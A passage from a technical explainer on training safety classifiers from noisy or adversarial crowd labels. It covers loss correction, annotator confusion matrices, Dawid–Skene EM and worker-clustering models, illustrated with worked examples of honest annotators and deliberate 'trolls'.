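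- after a report of "safe": [(1 − *b*) *L*(safe) − *a* *L*(unsafe)] / *d*
- after a report of "unsafe": [(1 − *a*) *L*(unsafe) − *b* *L*(safe)] / *d*

For a troll's "safe", the corrected loss is 4/3 × *L*(unsafe) − 1/3 × *L*(safe), so the report counts mainly as evidence for the opposite label. On an unsafe text, a troll reports "safe" 80% of the time and "unsafe" 20%. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions cancels the *L*(safe) terms and leaves *L*(unsafe), the loss the true label would have given.

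The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that for any classifier, its expected value on the reports equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for error rates that sum to less than 1, so their proof doesn't cover these trolls, whose rates sum to 1.6. But the algebra only requires *d* to be nonzero, and *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) notes that the matrix becomes invertible again above the threshold.

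*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends this method to more than two labels and calls it backward correction. It also gives an alternative, forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. Multiplying the classifier's output by the annotator's matrix gives a prediction of the annotator's report, which the loss compares with the actual report. If the classifier gives a text a 90% chance of being unsafe, the predicted probability that a troll reports "unsafe" is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. After training, the operator removes the matrix and uses the classifier's own output.

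Forward correction has a weaker guarantee. The corrected loss may differ from the true loss for some classifiers, but the same classifier minimises both if the model is flexible enough and the loss is of a suitable kind, such as cross-entropy. The method never inverts the matrix, but the matrix must still be invertible. Otherwise, different predictions about the text would lead to the same prediction about the report, and there would be no way to tell from the data which was right.

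Forward correction has the weaker guarantee but often works better in practice, because backward correction can produce negative losses. For the text with a 90% chance of being unsafe, a troll's "safe" gives a corrected loss of about −0.63, and the loss falls without limit as the classifier becomes more certain. A large network can therefore reduce its loss by becoming extremely confident about individual training texts. In one of Patrini and colleagues' experiments, with 100 kinds of image and 60% of labels switched to a similar kind, accuracy was 17% without correction, 37% with backward correction and 68% with forward correction, compared with 69% when training on clean labels.

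Backward and forward correction did about equally well on text. Patrini and colleagues flipped 40% of one label and 5% of the other in a collection of film reviews, which lowered a simple network's accuracy from 87% to 58%. With the true matrix, backward correction raised accuracy to 82% and forward correction to 81%. With a matrix estimated from the noisy labels, backward correction reached 77% and forward correction 73%.

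An operator can also train on the raw reports and correct the classifier's output afterwards, because the matrix links the probability of each report to the probability of each true label (*Dual T*, 2020). If a classifier trained on the whole crowd predicts a 58% chance of an "unsafe" report, the chance that the text is unsafe is (0.58 − 0.4)/0.2 = 90%. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the prediction by five, so a prediction of 62% would give an impossible 110%.

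If the operator only needs a yes-or-no decision, moving the classifier's threshold is enough. Natarajan and colleagues show that noise of this kind shifts the point at which the classifier should switch from "safe" to "unsafe". In the earlier crowd, where half the annotators are helpers and half mark everything safe, the classifier should switch when the predicted probability of an "unsafe" report passes 25%, instead of 50%. With that threshold, it can learn the right decision from the same reports on which plain training fails.

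When the noise doesn't move the threshold, correction may be unnecessary. The example crowd has equal error rates of 40%, so the more common report on any kind of text is still right. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that ignoring the noise is then nearly the best strategy for a learner with only noisy data. They tested this strategy on a benchmark of images mislabelled by real people, fitting a simple classifier to features learned without labels, and got the best results reported at the time. Ignoring the noise fails where the more common report is wrong, as it is when only the trolls' reports are counted.

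### Why groups matter

One matrix for the whole crowd gives the right answer on average, but it wastes most of the information. When the matrix is known, the variance of the recovered share is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*n* *d*²),

where *n* is the number of labels. Dividing by a small *d* magnifies the random variation in the reports. The pooled determinant is the average of the groups' determinants, so the helpers' 1 and the trolls' −0.6 largely cancel and leave 0.2.

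The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for 10,000 labels split evenly between the groups.

| Labels used | Number | *q* | *d* | Standard error of the 10% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, under one matrix | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 2.5 points |
| Trolls only, with their own matrix | 5,000 | 0.74 | −0.6 | 1.0 point |
| Helpers only | 5,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.42 points |
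| Both groups, corrected separately and combined | 10,000 | – | – | 0.39 points |

Pooling all the data gives an estimate with about 5.7 times the variance of one that uses only the trolls' half. The formula assumes that each pooled label comes from a randomly drawn user. If exactly half of the labels come from each group, the factor is still 3.3.

Pooling can even destroy all the information in the labels. If trolls supply 62.5% of the labels, the pooled matrix has 0.5 in every cell and a determinant of zero, so it can't be inverted, although each group's own matrix can.

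Training a classifier follows the same pattern. Under Natarajan and colleagues' error bound, training on the pooled crowd's labels requires 25 times as many labels as training on clean data, as it would for any data with 40% random noise. Training on the trolls' labels with their own matrix requires only 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) prove in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* that no learning algorithm can avoid some penalty of this kind. Similarly, when several people label each text, keeping their labels separate can beat merging them if error rates are high or labelers are few (*To Aggregate or Not?*, 2022).

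### Where correction fails

The reports of an annotator who marks everything safe carry no information. For this annotator, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so *d* = 0 and the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Backward correction would divide by zero. Forward correction predicts the report "safe" with certainty for every text, so the loss is always zero and the classifier learns nothing from this annotator.

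A nearly singular matrix is more dangerous, because the formula still gives an answer. Suppose the operator believes that half the labels come from trolls when 55% do. The crowd then reports 45.2% of texts as unsafe, and the correction turns this into (0.452 − 0.4)/0.2 = 26% instead of the true 10%. If 45% of the labels come from trolls, the estimate is −6%. The operator can tell from a negative share that the assumed rates are wrong, but 26% looks plausible.

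Collecting more reports doesn't reduce this error, which comes from the matrix. In an East African study that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from the test's false-alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected women. When the condition is rare, as unsafe texts often are, a small error in the false-alarm rate affects almost every case.

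Using old error rates on a new crowd is risky for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied AI judges that grade two models' answers. Using one set of error rates for both models when the true rates differ biases the comparison, and the bias grows with 1/*d*. On biology questions, one judge had a determinant of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and a comparison with shared rates ranked the worse model first with high confidence. An operator who corrects every month's reports with the same matrix could likewise mistake an influx of trolls for a rise in abuse.

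Using the wrong error rates harms a classifier less than it harms an estimate of the share. When Natarajan and colleagues misstated the rates by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy usually changed little. A classifier only has to put each text on the right side of a threshold, and when the two error rates are equal and below one half, the threshold doesn't depend on their exact value.

A network can memorise false reports even when the matrix is perfect. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested forward correction with the true matrix on image data. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than without correction. The guarantees apply to unlimited data, but when the data are finite, a large network can fit each report separately. It then predicts whichever true label makes that report most likely.

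Memorisation is another reason to keep the groups apart. Under the pooled matrix, the most likely true label behind each report is the reported one, so a network that memorises everything gets 60% of its labels right. With separate matrices, it keeps the helpers' labels, reverses the trolls', and gets 90% right. The operator should still stop training early.

### Discarding, down-weighting or inverting

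An operator who has identified the trolls can discard, down-weight or invert their reports. Down-weighting a troll's uncorrected labels is the worst choice, because they still train the classifier toward wrong answers. In the example, giving the trolls' labels half weight would make 27% of the weighted labels wrong, while discarding them would leave no wrong labels.

Once each source's labels have been corrected for its error rates, it makes sense to give noisier sources less weight. Scott and Zhang (2019) do this in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*. For sources with equal error rates on both labels, the best weight is proportional to *n* *d*², where *n* is the number of labels from the source and *d* is 1 minus twice its error rate. Their theory requires each source's two error rates to sum to less than 1, so the reports of a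 troll who errs 80% of the time must first be reversed, which lowers the error rate to 20%. Each reversed label then gets 0.36 times the weight of a label from a helper who makes no errors. Weighting matters most when some sources are nearly random. In Scott and Zhang's example, nine sources have 1% errors and a tenth has 49%, and weighting all ten equally makes the error bound about fifteen times larger than the best weights do.

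The next table uses the same measure to compare the options, giving the number of clean labels that 100 reports from the example crowd are worth under each. The last column assumes a filter that flags 87% of the trolls and 15% of the helpers, like the simple count of disagreements described earlier. It also assumes that the operator knows the error rates of the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Treatment of flagged users | Filter makes no mistakes | Filter makes mistakes |
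|---|---|---|
| None: pool everyone | 4 | 4 |
| Discard their labels | 50 | 30 |
| Reverse their labels, weight everyone equally | 64 | 33 |
| Correct and weight each group separately | 68 | 37 |

Most of the gain comes from separating the groups. Inversion adds less and has a larger downside. Discarding a helper by mistake loses about ten correct labels, while inverting their labels adds about ten false ones. An operator who treated everyone the imperfect filter flagged as a troll would estimate from their reports that 26% of texts are unsafe. Flipping single labels carried the same risk against SafetyMix's ordinary trolls.

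The operator can allow for this doubt by averaging the two matrices. If a user is a troll with probability τ, the averaged matrix has determinant 1 − 1.6τ. This falls from 1 for a user who is certainly a helper to zero at τ = 62.5%, and reaches −0.6 for a user who is certainly a troll. Reports from a user near 62.5% should therefore get almost no weight, and the operator should invert reports only when τ is above that point. The same kind of signed weight can apply to annotators who compare two replies.

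Inversion also assumes that trolls will continue to lie at the same rate. A troll who discovers that the operator inverts their reports can start labelling honestly, and every inverted label is then false. Discarding trolls' labels avoids this risk, so it is the safer choice when helpers are plentiful, but it leaves too few labels when helpers are scarce. If 90% of users were trolls, discarding their labels would leave 10 clean labels out of every 100, while correcting them with an accurate matrix would give the equivalent of 42.

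## How are error rates estimated when several people label the same item?

In practice, the operator doesn't know the error rates and has to estimate them from the annotators' reports. When several people label each text, their disagreements are enough to do this, provided the operator makes some assumption about who is honest.

### Where majority vote fails

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine several labels, and it was still the most common method in practice according to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019). It gives every annotator the same weight. In the example below, annotators A and B make no mistakes, C misses one unsafe text, and D flips every label. B doesn't label text 6.

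| Text | True label | A | B | C | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 3, 4, 5 | Safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 6 | Unsafe | unsafe | – | safe | safe | safe |

The majority is right about the first five texts and wrong about the sixth, where C makes an honest mistake, D lies, and together they outvote A. Majority vote doesn't take into account that D contradicted everyone else on all five earlier texts, which is a good reason to read D's "safe" as "unsafe".

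One way to improve on majority vote is to weight people by how often they have agreed with the consensus. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated a crowd in which adversarial workers were right about 15% of the time and ordinary workers about 60%. Majority vote recovered 71% of the true labels and the weighted vote 78%. But their weights run from 0 to 1, so at best D's reports are ignored, which leaves only A's and C's conflicting reports on text 6. Methods that estimated the probability of each label did 3 to 10 points better than the weighted vote.

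### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the model to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. It is still in use. For example, Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used it to merge crowd labels for about 15,000 video clips.

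The model describes how the reports come about. Each text is unsafe with probability π, the class frequency. Each annotator *j* has their own transition matrix *P*ⱼ, and reports *r* with probability *P*ⱼ(*r* | true label). Given the true label, the annotators report independently, so the probability of a set of reports is a product. For text *i*, let *U*ᵢ be the product of *P*ⱼ(*r*ᵢⱼ | unsafe) over everyone who labelled it, and *S*ᵢ the product of *P*ⱼ(*r*ᵢⱼ | safe). Since the true label is unknown, the likelihood of all the reports adds up both possibilities for each text:

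likelihood = product over texts of [π *U*ᵢ + (1 − π) *S*ᵢ].

The best estimates are the values of π and the matrices that maximise this likelihood. No formula gives them directly, because estimating the error rates requires the true labels, which must themselves be estimated using the error rates. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates.

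**E-step.** Take the current π and matrices as correct, and compute the probability *w*ᵢ that each text is unsafe:

*w*ᵢ = π *U*ᵢ / [π *U*ᵢ + (1 − π) *S*ᵢ].

**M-step.** Take these probabilities as correct, and re-estimate everything else by weighted counting:

- π = the average of *w*ᵢ over all texts
- *P*ⱼ("unsafe" | unsafe) = the sum of *w*ᵢ over the texts *j* called unsafe, divided by the sum of *w*ᵢ over all the texts *j* labelled
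- *P*ⱼ("unsafe" | safe) = the same ratio with 1 − *w*ᵢ in place of *w*ᵢ

No round ever lowers the likelihood. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

The E-step is a weighted vote. Each report adds log[*P*ⱼ(*r* | unsafe) / *P*ⱼ(*r* | safe)] to the log-odds of "unsafe". If an annotator is equally accurate on safe and unsafe text, their vote has a weight of 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 0.4 at 60%, zero at 50% and −1.4 at 20%. A troll's vote therefore counts against the label the troll chose, which isn't possible with Burke and Klein's weights.

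Class frequency also matters. When unsafe texts are rare, even a fairly accurate annotator's "unsafe" labels are often wrong. Some versions, including the one Zhang and colleagues analyse, assume the two labels are equally common, but an operator looking for rare abuse should estimate π instead.

### One round by hand

EM needs starting values. For the six texts above, each *w*ᵢ can start at the share of annotators who called the text unsafe, which is 0.75 for texts 1 and 2, 0.25 for texts 3 to 5, and 0.33 for text 6. These add up to 2.58, so the M-step gives π = 2.58/6 = 0.43.

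Annotator A called texts 1, 2 and 6 unsafe. Their probabilities sum to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.33 = 1.83, so A's estimated detection rate is 1.83/2.58 = 0.71. The same three texts have a combined weight of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.67 = 1.17 as safe texts, out of 3.42 for all six, so A's estimated false-alarm rate is 0.34. Doing the same for everyone gives:

| Annotator | Reports "unsafe" when safe | Reports "unsafe" when unsafe |
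|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.29 |

After one pass, D already looks like someone whose reports point the wrong way. In the E-step, text 6 has "unsafe" from A and "safe" from C and D:

- if unsafe: 0.43 × 0.71 × 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.091
- if safe: 0.57 × 0.34 × 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.056

The probability that text 6 is unsafe is now 0.091/(0.091 + 0.056), or 62%, and the majority's verdict is overturned. D's "safe" tipped the balance. Further rounds strengthen the conclusion:

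| Probability of being unsafe | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts 1 and 2 | 75% | 98% | >99% | >99% |
| Texts 3, 4 and 5 | 25% | 3% | <1% | <1% |
| Text 6 | 33% | 62% | 92% | >99% |

In the final matrices, D reverses every label and C misses one unsafe text in three. Both estimates are correct here, but six texts are far too few to justify near-certainty about text 6. EM treats its estimated matrices as exact, and it assigns an error rate of zero to someone who has made no mistakes in three texts.

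Bayesian versions avoid this by starting each annotator with a prior, which acts like a few imaginary labels. The guide to the statistics program Stan suggests a prior that gives an expected accuracy of 83% when there are two possible labels. When data are scarce, a prior this favourable can overestimate a bad annotator's accuracy. A troll who has seen one unsafe text and called it safe would still have an estimated 71% chance of labelling the next one correctly. With flat priors, the most probable error rates under the same model match Dawid and Skene's estimates.

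### What the starting point assumes

Starting from the vote shares means assuming that most people are honest. If the operator started from the opposite assumption, with texts 1 and 2 at 25%, texts 3 to 5 at 75% and text 6 at 67%, every step above would be mirrored. EM would estimate that D is the only honest annotator and that texts 3, 4 and 5 are the unsafe ones, and this solution would have the same likelihood as the original. Because of this label-swap ambiguity, the starting point determines which solution EM reaches. If every text starts at 50%, EM reaches neither, because each person's two columns come out identical and further rounds don't change the estimates.

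Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, report that starting from majority vote virtually removes the risk of a flipped solution. A flip becomes likely when more than half the labels are wrong, but they consider such data uninformative. That isn't right when the wrong labels come from trolls, because flipped labels are as informative as honest ones once the operator knows who is flipping. Starting from majority vote fails in that case because it assumes that the majority is honest.

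Other common starting points rely on much the same assumption. For example, *SkillAggregation* (2024) draws each annotator's initial accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. An operator can also start from trusted labels, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400. Another option is a spectral method, which computes rough matrices from how often groups of annotators agree. The starting point matters even apart from the swap, because EM can stop at different solutions from different starting points.

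It is better to start from vote shares than from majority labels. Suppose two accurate annotators and three who mark everything safe label a collection in which 10% of texts are unsafe. The majority label is safe for every text, so starting from majority labels leaves no unsafe examples to learn from. With vote shares, the unsafe texts start with a 40% probability of being unsafe and the safe texts with zero, and one round of estimation raises the 40% to 91%. The reports of the three annotators who mark everything safe cancel out because they are the same for every text.

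Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, found a real case of this in Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label phrases in a text. One self-confessed spammer chose the most common of four labels almost every time. In the player's estimated matrix, that label had a probability of at least 92% whatever the true label was, so the model gave the player's votes almost no influence.

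### How much the model gains on real labels

The Dawid–Skene model seems to improve on majority vote most when annotators differ most from one another. On the Phrase Detectives data, it recovered 94% of the labels and majority vote recovered 88%. On a collection of sentence pairs labelled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figures were 92% and 90%. On two other Mechanical Turk datasets, where most annotators were good, the model did not improve on majority vote.

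Wullschleger and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels of up to half the annotators of a set of animal photographs. The advantage of model-based methods over majority vote grew with the number of bad annotators. When few annotators were bad, Dawid–Skene did better than models that also estimate each item's difficulty, but it did worse when many were. With 15 kinds of animal to choose from, the simulated adversaries gave random answers instead of reversed ones, so the test covers spammers more than annotators who deliberately give wrong labels.

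### Why ten labels per user are too few

Dawid–Skene estimates a separate confusion matrix for each annotator, but most annotators label very few items. Half of the 294 Phrase Detectives players labelled 13 items or fewer, while the busiest labelled 3,395.

Rare unsafe texts make this worse. With ten labels per user and 10% unsafe texts, a user sees one unsafe text on average, and 35% of users see none. The standard error of a miss rate *b* estimated from *n* unsafe texts is √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*). For a troll who misses 80% of unsafe texts, that is 0.4 with one text, which can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. Pooling ten similar users gives ten unsafe texts on average and a standard error of about 0.13. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 64 unsafe texts, which means about 640 labels from one person or ten labels from each of 64 similar people. These figures assume that the operator knows the true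 labels, so the real errors are larger.

Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point by counting unknowns, which grow in proportion to the number of annotators. With two labels and 1,000 users, the Dawid–Skene model has 2,001 unknowns. If every user is either a helper or one kind of troll, there are only six: two error rates for each group, the share of trolls, and the share of unsafe texts.

Ten labels are too few to estimate a person's matrix well, but enough to tell which of two known matrices fits better. Suppose helpers are right 95% of the time and trolls 20% of the time. A troll is then 16 times as likely as a helper to give a wrong label, and a helper is 4.75 times as likely as a troll to give a right one. If the groups are equally large, a user with three wrong labels out of ten has a 7% chance of being a troll, and a user with four wrong has an 85% chance. Classifying everyone with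 four or more errors as a troll would misclassify about one user in 1,000 from each group. This calculation again assumes that the true labels are known, but it shows why estimating by group works. The matrix is estimated from the group's pooled labels, so each person's ten labels are needed only to identify their group.

### The mixture model

In the group version, each user belongs to an unknown group *h* with probability *G*ₕ, and everyone in the group shares the matrix *P*ₕ. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) call this the worker clustering model in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*. The texts' labels and the users' groups are both unknown, and estimating one depends on the other. An exact calculation would have to go through every combination of labels and groups, so Imamura and colleagues use variational inference, an approximation that treats uncertainty about the labels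 as separate from uncertainty about the groups.

Let *w*ᵢ(*k*) be the probability that text *i* has true label *k*, and *u*ⱼ(*h*) the probability that user *j* belongs to group *h*. In its standard form, the approximation repeats these updates, where ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1:

- texts: *w*ᵢ(*k*) ∝ πₖ × exp[ Σⱼ Σₕ *u*ⱼ(*h*) log *P*ₕ(*r*ᵢⱼ | *k*) ]
- users: *u*ⱼ(*h*) ∝ *G*ₕ × exp[ Σᵢ Σₖ *w*ᵢ(*k*) log *P*ₕ(*r*ᵢⱼ | *k*) ]
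- shares: πₖ = the average of *w*ᵢ(*k*) over texts, and *G*ₕ = the average of *u*ⱼ(*h*) over users
- matrices: *P*ₕ(*r* | *k*) = the sum of *u*ⱼ(*h*) *w*ᵢ(*k*) over all labels equal to *r*, divided by the same sum over all labels

The update for texts is the Dawid–Skene vote, except that each user votes with a blend of the groups' matrices. The update for users repeats the ten-label calculation above, but the true labels are now uncertain. The last line pools labels across users, so every label from a likely troll helps to estimate the trolls' matrix.

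The groups need different starting matrices, for example one mostly right and one mostly wrong, because identical matrices would stay identical. The label-swap ambiguity also remains.

Imamura and colleagues simulated 100 workers and 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. Honest workers were right about 91% of the time and adversaries about 9%. When each worker labelled 100 tasks, Dawid–Skene and the clustering model both stayed accurate with nearly half the workers adversarial. When each labelled two or ten, Dawid–Skene fell almost to chance as adversaries approached half the crowd, while the clustering model kept its accuracy. These two settings are extremely sparse. Ten labels per worker averages one label per task, and two per worker leaves at least 800 tasks unlabelled. For unlabelled tasks, no method can do better than guess the more common answer, which was right 70% of the time.

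The table gives their error rates on three real collections, in percent.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Bird photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8.1 | 24.1 | 18.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 7.6 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| One shared matrix | 11.4 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| At most 2 groups | 7.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| At most 10 groups | 6.8 | 11.1 | 17.0 |

Using a single confusion matrix for all annotators is less accurate than majority vote on two of the three datasets. Clustering annotators into ten groups is more accurate than Dawid–Skene on two. The differences are small in absolute terms, at seven sentence pairs out of 800 and five birds out of 108.

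### Communities with room for individual differences

People in the same group rarely have identical error rates. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) lets each person's matrix vary around their community's. Each community has a score for every possible report under each true label. A member's scores are the community's plus random deviations, and the softmax function converts them into the probabilities that make up the member's matrix. The estimated matrix stays close to the community's when a person has given few labels, but can move away from it once they have given thousands.

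Smaller deviations mean more pooling. At the setting Venanzi and colleagues used, most members of a community that is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question would be expected to have accuracies between about 89% and 91%. Members therefore nearly share a single matrix, except those whose own labels strongly contradict it.

The model was tested on nearly 1.4 million judgements by 3,948 workers. When labels were scarce, its largest leads over the next-best method on the four collections were 8.4, 7.5, 3.9 and 2.7 points. The abstract claims an average gain of 8%, but even these largest leads average only 5.6 points. With all the labels for items with known answers, the model was best on two collections and slightly behind the version without communities on the other two.

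In one collection, which resembles safety labelling, workers judged whether lists of search suggestions contained adult content. Majority vote was right on 93.4% of the lists, Dawid–Skene on 96.0% and the community model on 97.6%. Nearly all of these workers were accurate, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a crowd with many trolls. Another crowd, which compared pages of search results, was more mixed. About a fifth of its workers were accurate or mostly accurate, 47% nearly always preferred one page, and 34% nearly always reported no preference. The communities group workers by how they answer, and nothing suggests that their members meant any harm.

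Pooling everyone towards a single average is riskier. Paun and colleagues tested a version of Dawid–Skene that does this. It did at least as well as the original on the Mechanical Turk data but recovered only 89% of the Phrase Detectives labels, compared with the original's 94%. They attribute this to the crowd containing two groups, a few skilled players who did most of the work and many weaker ones. A crowd of helpers and trolls also contains two groups, and the average accuracy of 60% in the earlier example describes neither. The model would pull its accuracy estimates for helpers and trolls with few labels towards that average.

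### Choosing the number of groups

A model with too few groups estimates a single confusion matrix for helpers and trolls together, while a model with too many has too few labels in each group to estimate its matrix reliably. We can't choose the number of groups by maximizing the likelihood, because adding groups never lowers the maximum.

Venanzi and colleagues compare marginal likelihoods instead. For each number of communities, they calculate the probability of the reports, averaged over all the parameter values the prior allows, and choose the number that gives the highest probability. An extra community spreads the prior over more possibilities, so it raises this probability only if it explains the data much better. This method selected between two and four communities for each collection.

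Imamura and colleagues use a lower limit on the error rate that any method could achieve. With two labels, its main part is

*R* = *H*(π) − π(1 − π) × Σⱼ *D*ⱼ,

where *H*(π) is the uncertainty about a text's label before anyone reports, and *D*ⱼ measures how differently annotator *j* reports on safe and unsafe texts. Someone who marks everything safe has *D*ⱼ = 0, while a troll who flips 80% of labels has the same *D*ⱼ as a helper who is right 80% of the time. The operator can compute *R* from the estimated matrices without knowing any true labels, and then choose the number of groups with the lowest value. In their experiments, *R* and the actual error tended to fall together as the number of groups rose. On the dog breeds, this choice gave an error of 16.4%, slightly better than Dawid–Skene. But *R* has no penalty for extra groups, and it falls when the estimated matrices become more extreme,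 so it could reward overfitting.

A more direct check is to test how well each model predicts labels it has not seen. Paun and colleagues hid a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time and measured how well each model predicted them from the rest. On their smallest collection, with 177 items, Dawid–Skene predicted worse than a model with one matrix for everyone, a sign that it had overfitted. An operator could run the same test with two, three or more groups. However, no criterion is likely to find a type of troll with only a few members, because a separate matrix for them would barely improve the fit.

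### When a troll changes behaviour

All of these models assign each person one matrix, or one group, for their whole record. Suppose a troll labels 80 texts honestly and then flips the labels on the next 20. The estimated accuracy is 80%, so the model gives the 20 flipped labels the same weight as labels from a fairly reliable annotator. If the troll switches after 50 texts instead, the estimate is 50% and the model gives all 100 labels no weight. An operator who knew when the switch happened could use all 100 by reversing the flipped ones. Venanzi and colleagues leave changing behaviour to future work.

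Burke and Klein criticise test questions for the same reason, since a new worker's score on them doesn't show what the worker does later. They instead keep two counts for each person, adding one to α when the person agrees with the consensus and one to β when they don't, and estimate accuracy as α/(α + β). This estimate changes slowly for someone with a long record. After 100 honest labels and 50 lies, it is still about 67%, and it takes 100 lies to bring it down to 50%.

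The estimate responds faster to a change in a user's behavior if older labels count for less. If the counts shrink by 5% with each new label, the estimated accuracy of a user with a perfect record falls below 50% after 14 deliberately wrong labels in a row. But the estimate then depends mainly on the last twenty or so labels, about two of them on unsafe texts, so it is nearly as noisy as the estimate for a new user. Estimating error rates by group reduces this problem. An operator can divide a long record into stretches of ten labels and treat each stretch as a separate user, because ten labels are often enough to choose between the groups' matrices, which have already been estimated from the rest of the crowd.

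## When do the estimates converge to the truth?

EM returns estimates for any data, but they converge to the truth only if the reports determine the annotators' error rates uniquely and EM finds those rates. The one-coin model, where an annotator is equally accurate on safe and unsafe texts, is the simplest example of how disagreements alone can reveal who is reliable.

### Three annotators and a mirror image

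Reports and the true label *y* are coded as +1 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe". Annotator *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ and has skill *s*ᵢ = 2*p*ᵢ − 1. Skill is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses at random and −1 for someone who always gives the wrong label.

Now multiply two annotators' reports on the same text. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Given the true label, annotator *i*'s report averages *s*ᵢ*y*, and conditional independence allows us to multiply the averages:

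average product = *s*ᵢ*y* × *s*ⱼ*y* = *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, because *y*² = 1.

The true label has dropped out, so the operator can estimate *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ by counting agreements. Two annotators are not enough, since a product of 0.48 could come from skills of 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5. With three annotators there are three products and three unknowns. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, solve them with the formula

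*s*ₖ² = *C*ᵢₖ*C*ⱼₖ / *C*ᵢⱼ,

where *C*ᵢⱼ is the average product for annotators *i* and *j*. Take annotators A, B and C with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6:

| Pair | Share of texts on which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 26% | −0.48 |
| B and C | 32% | −0.36 |

For A, the formula gives 0.48 × (−0.48) / (−0.36) = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 or −0.8. For B and C it gives 0.36, so their skills are 0.6 or −0.6. The signs of the products show that A and B are on the same side and C is on the other, which leaves two solutions:

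| | A is right | B is right | C is right | Texts that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Mirror solution | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |

This is a numerical example of the label-swap ambiguity. All three annotators must be informative, because a random guesser's products are zero, and the formula would then divide by zero or give no useful estimate.

### Choosing the right solution

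Bonald and Combes choose the solution whose skills sum to more than zero. Here the true skills sum to 0.8 and the mirrored ones to −0.8, so the rule picks the true skills.

The rule depends on the annotators' total skill, not on how many of them are honest. Suppose three honest annotators are right 60% of the time, for a skill of 0.2 each, and one troll is wrong 95% of the time, for a skill of −0.9. The total is −0.3, so the rule picks the mirror solution even though most of the annotators are honest. In the earlier crowd of perfect helpers and trolls who flip 80% of labels, the total turns negative when trolls exceed 62.5% of the crowd, which is also where the pooled matrix becomes singular.

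An operator who knows that unsafe texts are a minority can instead use that fact to reject the mirror solution above, which implies that 90% of texts are unsafe, far too many for ordinary traffic. This test works however many trolls there are, but it can't help if the operator has balanced the collection so that about half the texts are unsafe. The operator can also use trusted labels to determine which solution is correct.

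### Why full matrices need triples

Most annotators have different error rates on safe and unsafe texts. With three annotators, that makes six unknown error rates, and the share of unsafe texts is a seventh unknown. The annotators' individual and pairwise reporting rates give only six equations, which are too few to determine all seven.

Adding annotators doesn't close this gap. If we code reports as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the covariance of two annotators' reports is π(1 − π)*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ, where π is the share of unsafe texts and *d*ᵢ is the determinant of annotator *i*'s matrix. If we raise π towards one half and shrink every *d* by the right common factor, all the covariances stay the same. The next table compares two crowds, each with three identical annotators.

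| | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that are unsafe | 10% | 20% |
| Unsafe texts reported "unsafe" | 80% | 59% |
| Safe texts reported "unsafe" | 10% | 6.5% |
| One annotator reports "unsafe" | 17% | 17% |
| Two given annotators both do | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| All three do | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) note in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* that second moments, the statistics of pairs, generally fail to identify even simple models with hidden labels. Their method adds third moments, the statistics of triples, so it needs three conditionally independent views of each hidden label. In crowdsourcing, three groups of annotators can supply these views.

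The calculation is short when there are two labels. Let *S* be the table of how often groups 1 and 2 give each combination of reports, and let *T* be the same table counting only texts that group 3 called unsafe. Then

*T S*⁻¹ = *P*₁ × (diagonal matrix of group 3's "unsafe" rates) × *P*₁⁻¹.

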